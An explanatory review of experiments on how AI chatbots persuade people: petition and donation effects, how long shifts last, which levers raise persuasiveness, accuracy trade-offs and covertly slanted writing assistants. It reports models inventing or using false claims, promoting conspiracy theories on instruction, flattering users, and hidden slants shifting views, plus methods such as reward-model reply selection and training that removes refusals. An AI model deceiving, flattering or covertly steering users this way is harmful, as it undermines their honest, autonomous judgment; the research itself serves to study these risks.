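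Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But those experiments vary a lot, and no one in Hackenburg and colleagues' study discussed the petition with a human. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore come from having any friendly seven-minute discussion of a petition just before being asked to sign it.

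Attitudes toward the petitions also shifted, but only by 0.15 SD in the second experiment. Exploratory results help explain why many more people signed even though attitudes changed little. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. Many of the extra signatures probably came from people who already agreed with the cause but had not acted on it, an effect that campaigners call mobilisation and spend a lot of money to achieve.

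The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions. One told the model to give facts about the issue. Others told it to stir emotion, to get the person to plan exactly when and how they would act, or to lead them through a series of small commitments. Giving facts changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. So the strategy that the models used against the debaters may be wrong for a campaign that needs people to act.

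The effects on attitudes and on signing were essentially unrelated, both across the eight strategies (a correlation of 0.18) and across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. They may be right, but with only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation in signing for attitudes to predict. The reversal for factual arguments is better evidence for their conclusion, because in both experiments facts gave the models a clear advantage in changing attitudes but none in getting signatures.

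The last of the four experiments with experts measured behaviour again, this time donations to charity. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral topic with a model, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, one of the strategies from the petition experiments.

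In the November 2026 version of the paper, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. Claude was well ahead in both, but the ratio between the two effects is unreliable. The June version's headline claim that AI was nearly three times as effective rests on that ratio, yet its interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. If the true effect was near the top of that range, Claude's effect was well under twice as large, and if it was near the bottom, the ratio means very little.

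It is easy to give away a pound received a few minutes earlier, and signing a petition is similarly easy. Both experiments show that people will act on what a model tells them when the action takes a minute and they give up almost nothing. Street and doorstep fundraisers often ask for a monthly payment from a person's own bank account, and nobody has shown that a chatbot would be better at persuading people to agree to one.

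### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to answer the questions again. About ten months had passed since most of the conversations with debaters and online workers, and about five since those with canvassers. The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked with Claude no longer gave detectably more of it than the control group. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, and it covers only the people who came back.

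Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and in the social media test by Velez and colleagues, about 60% remained after three weeks. Different teams ran these studies with different models and issues, but together the results suggest that roughly half the effect on a policy opinion disappears within a month and most of the rest within a year.

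The conspiracy experiment is the exception, since its effect did not shrink over two months. Someone who learns that a particular piece of evidence for a plot is false may have no reason to believe it again, whereas someone who hears twenty good arguments for a higher pension age will forget most of them and encounter opposing arguments from other people and in newspapers. If this explanation is right, corrections of specific factual beliefs should last longer than shifts in policy preferences, even when the "correction" is false.

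A conversation that moves a voter by 10 points in the last week of an election campaign could still have most of that effect on polling day, while the same conversation in the spring would leave a shift of perhaps 1 or 2 points by the autumn. A campaign could try to make up the loss by talking to the same people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether this sustains the effect or adds to it.

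## What makes a model persuasive, and must it tell the truth?

An operator who wants a chatbot to change more minds can choose a larger model, train it further, rewrite its instructions or give it details about the user. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much each choice adds to persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but this includes repeat participation by many of the 42,357 different people who took part. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

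The table shows how far a conversation moved opinion without each change, in points on a 100-point scale, and how much the change added.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in pretraining | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 | about 40% |
| Reward model, added to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
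| Reward model, added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Details about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

### Size and post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to pretrain it. Each tenfold increase was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the team gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same basic training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase was associated with 1.8 more points.

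Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, while Grok-3, which probably took about 12 times as much computation to pretrain, moved them 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, moved them 8.6. Across the whole third experiment, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size. They are probably right, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, and the size of both versions is an outside estimate, so we can't tell from this comparison which change in training made the difference.

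The team's own post-training gives cleaner evidence. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. They then tried a reward model. It was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would move.

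At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them all, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Suppose a user objects that free bus travel would cost too much. The drafts might include an expression of sympathy, figures for what fares bring in, and a question about what the user would rather spend the money on. If the reward model predicts shifts of 6, 9 and 5 points respectively, the user sees the reply with the fare figures. This method doesn't change the persuading model, so all of the gain comes from discarding its weaker drafts.

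The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of 51% presumably comes from this increase. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the small model only drafted the replies. The reward model that chose among them was a specially trained GPT-4o, and its training took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Whether a small model could also choose the replies is an open question.

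Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. Their drafts may be too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. The last stage, preference optimisation, used pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. They then had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage, while preference optimisation had no detectable further effect.

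The models' starting points may explain the disagreement. The models in the British experiments could already hold an ordinary conversation before they saw any persuasive examples. Dalmiere's model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so the next stage of training may mainly have taught it to argue normally again. Dalmiere's study also deserves less weight because the team did not preregister it and because one of its results conflicts with most earlier experiments. In the study, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did.

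### Instructions and personal details

In every persuasive conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight sets of instructions at random. The basic set only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. Instructions to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instructions. People may be better at both than models are, since a stranger on the doorstep who listens carefully is probably more moving than a chatbot that does.

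The team also tested three ways of tailoring the argument to the user. They told the model the person's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included such details, or gave the details to the reward model. The details could also include age, gender, education and party. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Earlier tests of tailored written messages were too small to detect an effect of this size, so their results are compatible with these.

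*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined whether tailoring matters more when a chatbot gathers information about someone over time. In the study, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. Over the five days, people felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent, by similar amounts for all three versions. After the first day, people with a personalised model were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less inclined to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised one, but the gap later narrowed.

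On the first day, the version with memory had nothing to remember, so memory can't explain that early reluctance. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have made their replies seem presumptuous. The models were giving advice, and nobody had told them to change the user's politics. So the study weakens the general idea that familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive, but it doesn't test a campaign bot that remembers each voter's objections.

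To estimate what an operator could achieve by combining the most persuasive settings, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combined settings were predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

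### Do facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think models persuade mainly by giving information. They measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. "Bus use rose by a tenth last year" would count, but "everyone deserves to get around" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated closely (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages.

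Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight sets of instructions. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between settings, and for 75% among the commercial models.

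The team randomised the instructions, the models and the use of the reward model, so the effects of those choices on opinion are causal. They did not randomise the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts probably also makes its replies longer and changes their tone and choice of arguments, and any of these could account for some of the persuasion.

The reward model's persuasive gains seem to come only partly from adding claims. With open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.3 points of persuasion. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that gain. The remaining six sevenths must come from something else, perhaps better facts or better choices of which objection to answer.

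Two other experiments more directly restricted what models could say. In one, researchers limited the speed and length of models' replies, and the models lost their advantage over debaters, but the limits cut everything the models said, not only the facts. In the other, a study of voters, Lin and colleagues banned some models from using facts, which made them less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

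Chen and colleagues' own study is the hardest test of the information account so far. In August and November 2025, 19,145 people took part in two experiments on whether the US should raise its minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college tuition. Every model was tested both with basic instructions to persuade and with the same fact-based instructions that had worked well in Britain. The table shows effects as percentage-point differences in the share of people who ended up on the model's side, so they aren't comparable with the opinion-scale points above.

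| Model | Basic instructions | Fact-based instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over all the models, the fact-based instructions made no clear difference to persuasiveness. They made both GPT models much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues report that the instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but in August those gains were under one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

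To see what the models were doing differently, the team had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers didn't change opinions any more than the others. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, and least in those where it directly rebutted the user. GPT-5 suggested concrete actions unusually often under the basic instructions.

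These patterns are only correlations. A model may suggest calling a representative because the user has already been persuaded, and it may argue back because the user is resisting. The drop for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is stronger evidence, because instructions were randomly assigned to conversations. Newer models may offer plenty of facts without being asked, so that telling them to concentrate on facts mostly makes them drop other effective techniques. If so, adding facts helps a model that would otherwise use few of them, but only up to a point.

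In the same experiments, Claude was the most persuasive model on both issues in both months. In November, its average effect was 18.7 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. In August, Grok was roughly level with GPT-4.1. All these models have since been replaced, and the ranking changes with the instructions the models are given, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive their successors are.

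Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate talking about college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. This comparison is fairer than one with ads from older studies because participants were randomly assigned within one experiment, but the chatbots had far more time, with about 600 words per conversation.

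### More persuasive and less accurate

A model that persuades with facts could benefit its users if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, the team's cutoff for accuracy. Human fact-checkers gave similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.84, but they checked messages from only one of the 19 models.

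Several of the settings that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version and about 13 percentage points less accurate. Using the reward model with open models lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

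Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict, though. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and left persuasion about the same. Accuracy probably fell in other cases because a model has a limited number of solid facts about a topic such as rail fares, and adds doubtful claims when instructed to give more.

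If that is right, the false claims are a by-product of saying more and add little persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. For a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. The team also told one large Llama model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instructions. But the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more.

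### Does the truth have an advantage?

True claims may be easier to argue for, because there is usually more evidence for them and people can sometimes spot a bad argument. But someone who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can't check much of it during a conversation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants started near the middle of the 100-point belief scale, so their belief had room to rise or fall. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

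The table shows how far belief moved, and how many of the models' claims for the theories were false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
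| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the figures are changes from before to after the conversation. Earlier studies with the same design found almost no change in such a group, and comparing promotion with debunking doesn't require a control group.

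The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking led more people to abandon a theory altogether, while promotion more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

A model also persuaded people toward both right and wrong answers in a quiz with money at stake. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had 1,242 Americans either answer ten questions or try to influence someone else's answers. For each question, the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Some questions tested general knowledge, and others called for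 forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Others offered an invented alternative, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", a people who never existed, had no written language.

In an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong answers, raising their accuracy and earnings when it told the truth and lowering them when it lied. The researchers warned the quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", but forbade them to look anything up. At home, someone could check a general-knowledge answer in seconds, so the danger is probably greater for questions that a quick search doesn't settle.

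### Instructions to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, while arguing against them worked almost as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations.

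Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. So an accurate persuader persuades more easily when its conclusion is true. But the advantage is modest. Among conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, debunking was about 3 points stronger than promotion, with an interval from almost 0 to 6.

True statements can also mislead if a model picks them selectively. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations still raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each claim separately may not catch this problem, so a conversation in the British experiments could get a perfect accuracy score and still give a false picture.

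The instruction helps only if the operator wants accuracy. Someone spreading a conspiracy theory would leave it out, so a reliable safeguard has to come from the developer's training. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether four newer models had such a safeguard, and gave them permission to invent evidence. When instructed to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. Only 4% of its claims were false.

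A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, although three of the four models didn't refuse so consistently. Among those three, a higher share of false claims didn't go with more persuasion. Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two with about half their share of false claims, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

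### Correction and sharing

After each conversation that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, ending 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3 points below. The conditions for correction were close to ideal, because it came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and came with an admission of deceit. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, they will usually get no correction, or a general one weeks later.

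The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Yet Claude and Grok changed people's private beliefs at least as much when arguing for theories as when arguing against them.

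People may worry that their reputation will suffer if something they post turns out to be false. If they behave the same way outside the experiment, false beliefs from chatbots will spread less from person to person than corrections do. But nobody in the experiment posted anything, and people can still vote based on a new belief without sharing it.

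## Do slanted models move users without being told to persuade?

In most experiments so far, researchers told the model to persuade people. But a chatbot's answer can also be slanted when someone only asks it to finish a paragraph or explain a law. When researchers deliberately gave a model a strong slant, users' views shifted toward it, in one study about as far as after an open attempt to persuade them. Unaltered models had smaller effects, and the largest test of whether their slant matters found no effect.

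### A slanted writing assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first result of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

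The software secretly added an instruction before the writer's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other group, why it is bad. GPT-3's suggestions still matched the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the team added a similar instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

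Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for their assistant's view of social media, whether favourable or critical. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions moved by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, less than half as far as the posts did, so some people probably kept the assistant's sentences without coming to believe them. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but those who took four to six minutes also followed it.

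That experiment covered one fairly mild topic and measured opinions only after the writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) went further, with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. A control group wrote alone, a second group wrote while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and a third read a list of the model's arguments for the tests before writing without help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than the control group. Reading the list changed opinions less.

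Half a point is about 12% of the scale's range. The openly persuasive conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested moved people by the same amount. The topics differ, so the comparison is only rough, but the effect is large for a tool with no stated aim to persuade.

For the other experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance to see how much each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one person typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

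The AI's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on felons' voting rights and fracking, according to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026). Participants' opinions moved toward the suggestions, but the opinions of people who wrote alone did not, so a general drift to the left or right can't explain the result. The study measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the change lasts.

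### Chatbots with a hidden lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text before each message set the model's lean and reinforced it on the topic being discussed. Participants knew only that they would use an AI model to complete some tasks.

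In the opinion task, participants learned about two obscure topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives do. The liberal topics included the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law, and the conservative ones included covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% wanted the model's opinion.

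On the liberal topics, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in both parties, compared with the neutral version. The liberal version had no extra effect on these topics, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. On the conservative topics, the liberal version reduced support in both parties. The conservative version increased support among Democrats but not detectably among Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed.

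In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They sent a first draft to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final budget. The table shows, in percentage points of the budget, how people changed their drafts after talking with a model that leaned toward the opposite party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
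|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

Compared with the neutral version, the changes were statistically significant for veterans and education among Democrats, and for public safety and education among Republicans. People whose chatbot shared their party's lean also moved further in that direction. Each version had only about 50 users from each party, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

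In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views in a short audio message. The researchers told two versions of the model to hold one of the two positions as long as it was tenable, but did not tell them to persuade.

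The version of GPT-4o that held that feminism has not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points toward its position, while the version that held that feminism has gone too far moved them only 0.38 points. The two versions also argued differently. The first engaged with the user's own reasons in 85% of conversations. The second did so in 52%, and it changed the subject in more than half of its conversations.

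Frantzi and colleagues think that a model argues better for a position that its training favours. They acknowledge that good arguments may instead be scarcer on one side of this question. If training is the explanation, an operator would make a model more persuasive by exaggerating its existing lean than by reversing it.

### Models as their developers released them

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of unmodified models. While Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered US voters discussed his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three spoke more favourably of Biden.

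Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after five exchanges with the model. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Trump supporters gave him 2.5 more points and undecided voters 4.2 more, while his own supporters, who already gave him 93, did not change their scores. When the team counted each person as a vote for whoever had more points, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average share because undecided voters had started at an even split, so even a small shift toward Biden counted as a vote for him.

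Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts about the candidates instead of chatting. Compared with them, users of the three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points. This suggests the chats had an effect, but it doesn't show that the models' lean caused it. GPT-4, which leaned the least, had the largest estimated effect, though the gaps between models could be due to chance. Potter and colleagues say they don't know which aspect of the chats moved people.

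*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tests whether a model's own slant can shift users' views. For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues picked the models that had given the most conservative and the most liberal answers. In a preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans then said whether they supported one proposal on each topic, in most cases after talking with a model for three minutes. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

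The models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points further toward their side than the others did. The team detected no effect from the models that behaved naturally, and the result rules out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. They stopped recruiting early because more participants were unlikely to change that result. The paper also reports an average effect of 3.5 points across all the models, but that comes from the models instructed to argue.

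This is good evidence that an ordinary model's lean matters little in a short chat. It is weaker evidence about longer chats, since people typed nothing in 391 of the three-minute slots. The models may also have shown little of their lean. When Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT users to five newer models, a panel of other models rated 64% to 80% of the answers as neutral.

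A bigger limitation is that the test compares the more conservative models with the more liberal ones, so it would miss any push in the same direction that they share. A shared push is quite possible, because every model came out on the Democratic side on a survey of voters' policy views. Both results could be right, because Potter and colleagues instead compared people who had talked with a model with people who hadn't. That comparison would pick up a shared push, along with any effect of merely discussing the candidates with someone.

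Two other studies fit this explanation. In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six ordinary models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models' effects on opinion did not differ reliably, even though users found some models clearly more accurate and enjoyable than others. In the feminism study, a version of GPT-4o with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. The version told to hold the opposite view moved people about as far the other way.

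Models may also push users in a shared direction that has nothing to do with political parties. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed text of considerations that the same three models had supplied.

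Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted with a model put more weight on personal interests, especially their own success, relative to their relations with others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 SD, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. No group talked with a human, so the study can't show whether the models favour personal goals or whether any conversation about a dilemma has this effect.

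All these shifts come from paid studies, and most from a single sitting. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use had far smaller effects.

### Do users notice?

Most people in the social media experiment didn't seem to notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who didn't, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. Science News reports that in the larger follow-up, roughly three quarters of participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

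These ratings may overstate how often people failed to notice the slant. Someone the suggestions have just persuaded will find them more reasonable than before, so a high rating can result from persuasion as well as from missing the slant.

Chatbot users did somewhat better at noticing the slant. When Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether the model was biased, 54% of the people with a slanted version said it was. Those who recognised the slant were swayed about as much as those who did not. But this comparison is weak, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the slant.

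In their experiment on four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to be told before writing that the assistant was biased, and others to be told straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Costello and colleagues had more success when a model rebutted the specific false claims a person had heard. A writer given only a general warning still doesn't know which sentences to distrust or what the assistant has left out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that general warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues openly.

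Users also misjudge how far a conversation has moved them. Participants in the feminism study rated all three versions of the model as about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinion more than twice as far as the others. GPT-4o flattered users or avoided seriously challenging them in 87% to 98% of conversations. Users in those conversations felt that the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did. Because so few conversations lacked this behavior, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinion.

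### Facts, framing and the user's own words

A slanted model can influence someone in several ways at once. When asked about free bus travel, it might mention the rise in passengers but omit the cost. It might present the policy as a matter of fairness rather than taxes. In a writing assistant, it might suggest a sentence in favour, and a user who accepts it has argued for free buses in their own name.

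None of the experiments with slanted models isolates the effect of the choice of facts, because the models also differed in their framing and conclusions. The clearest evidence of that effect still comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which even the most accurate conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains their result, because they would expect arguments to change a writer's mind gradually, and the posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence. This early lean is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assistant could offer a suggestion before the writer had finished the first sentence, and a slanted sentence doesn't show that the writer's opinion had already changed.

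The evidence on framing only describes what the chatbots said. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Nobody tested these frames with the facts held constant. Also, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so they may simply have followed its recommendation. A proper test would give everyone the same facts and recommendation but vary the framing.

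The comparison between suggestions and a list is the best evidence on wording and writing. Both groups saw arguments from the model for standardised tests, but the group that wrote with suggestions moved further, so something other than reading the arguments must have mattered. The team suggests that people took slanted views into their own writing and that their attitudes followed. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why this might happen. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting it. Writing in favour of something may also make the arguments for it easier to recall.

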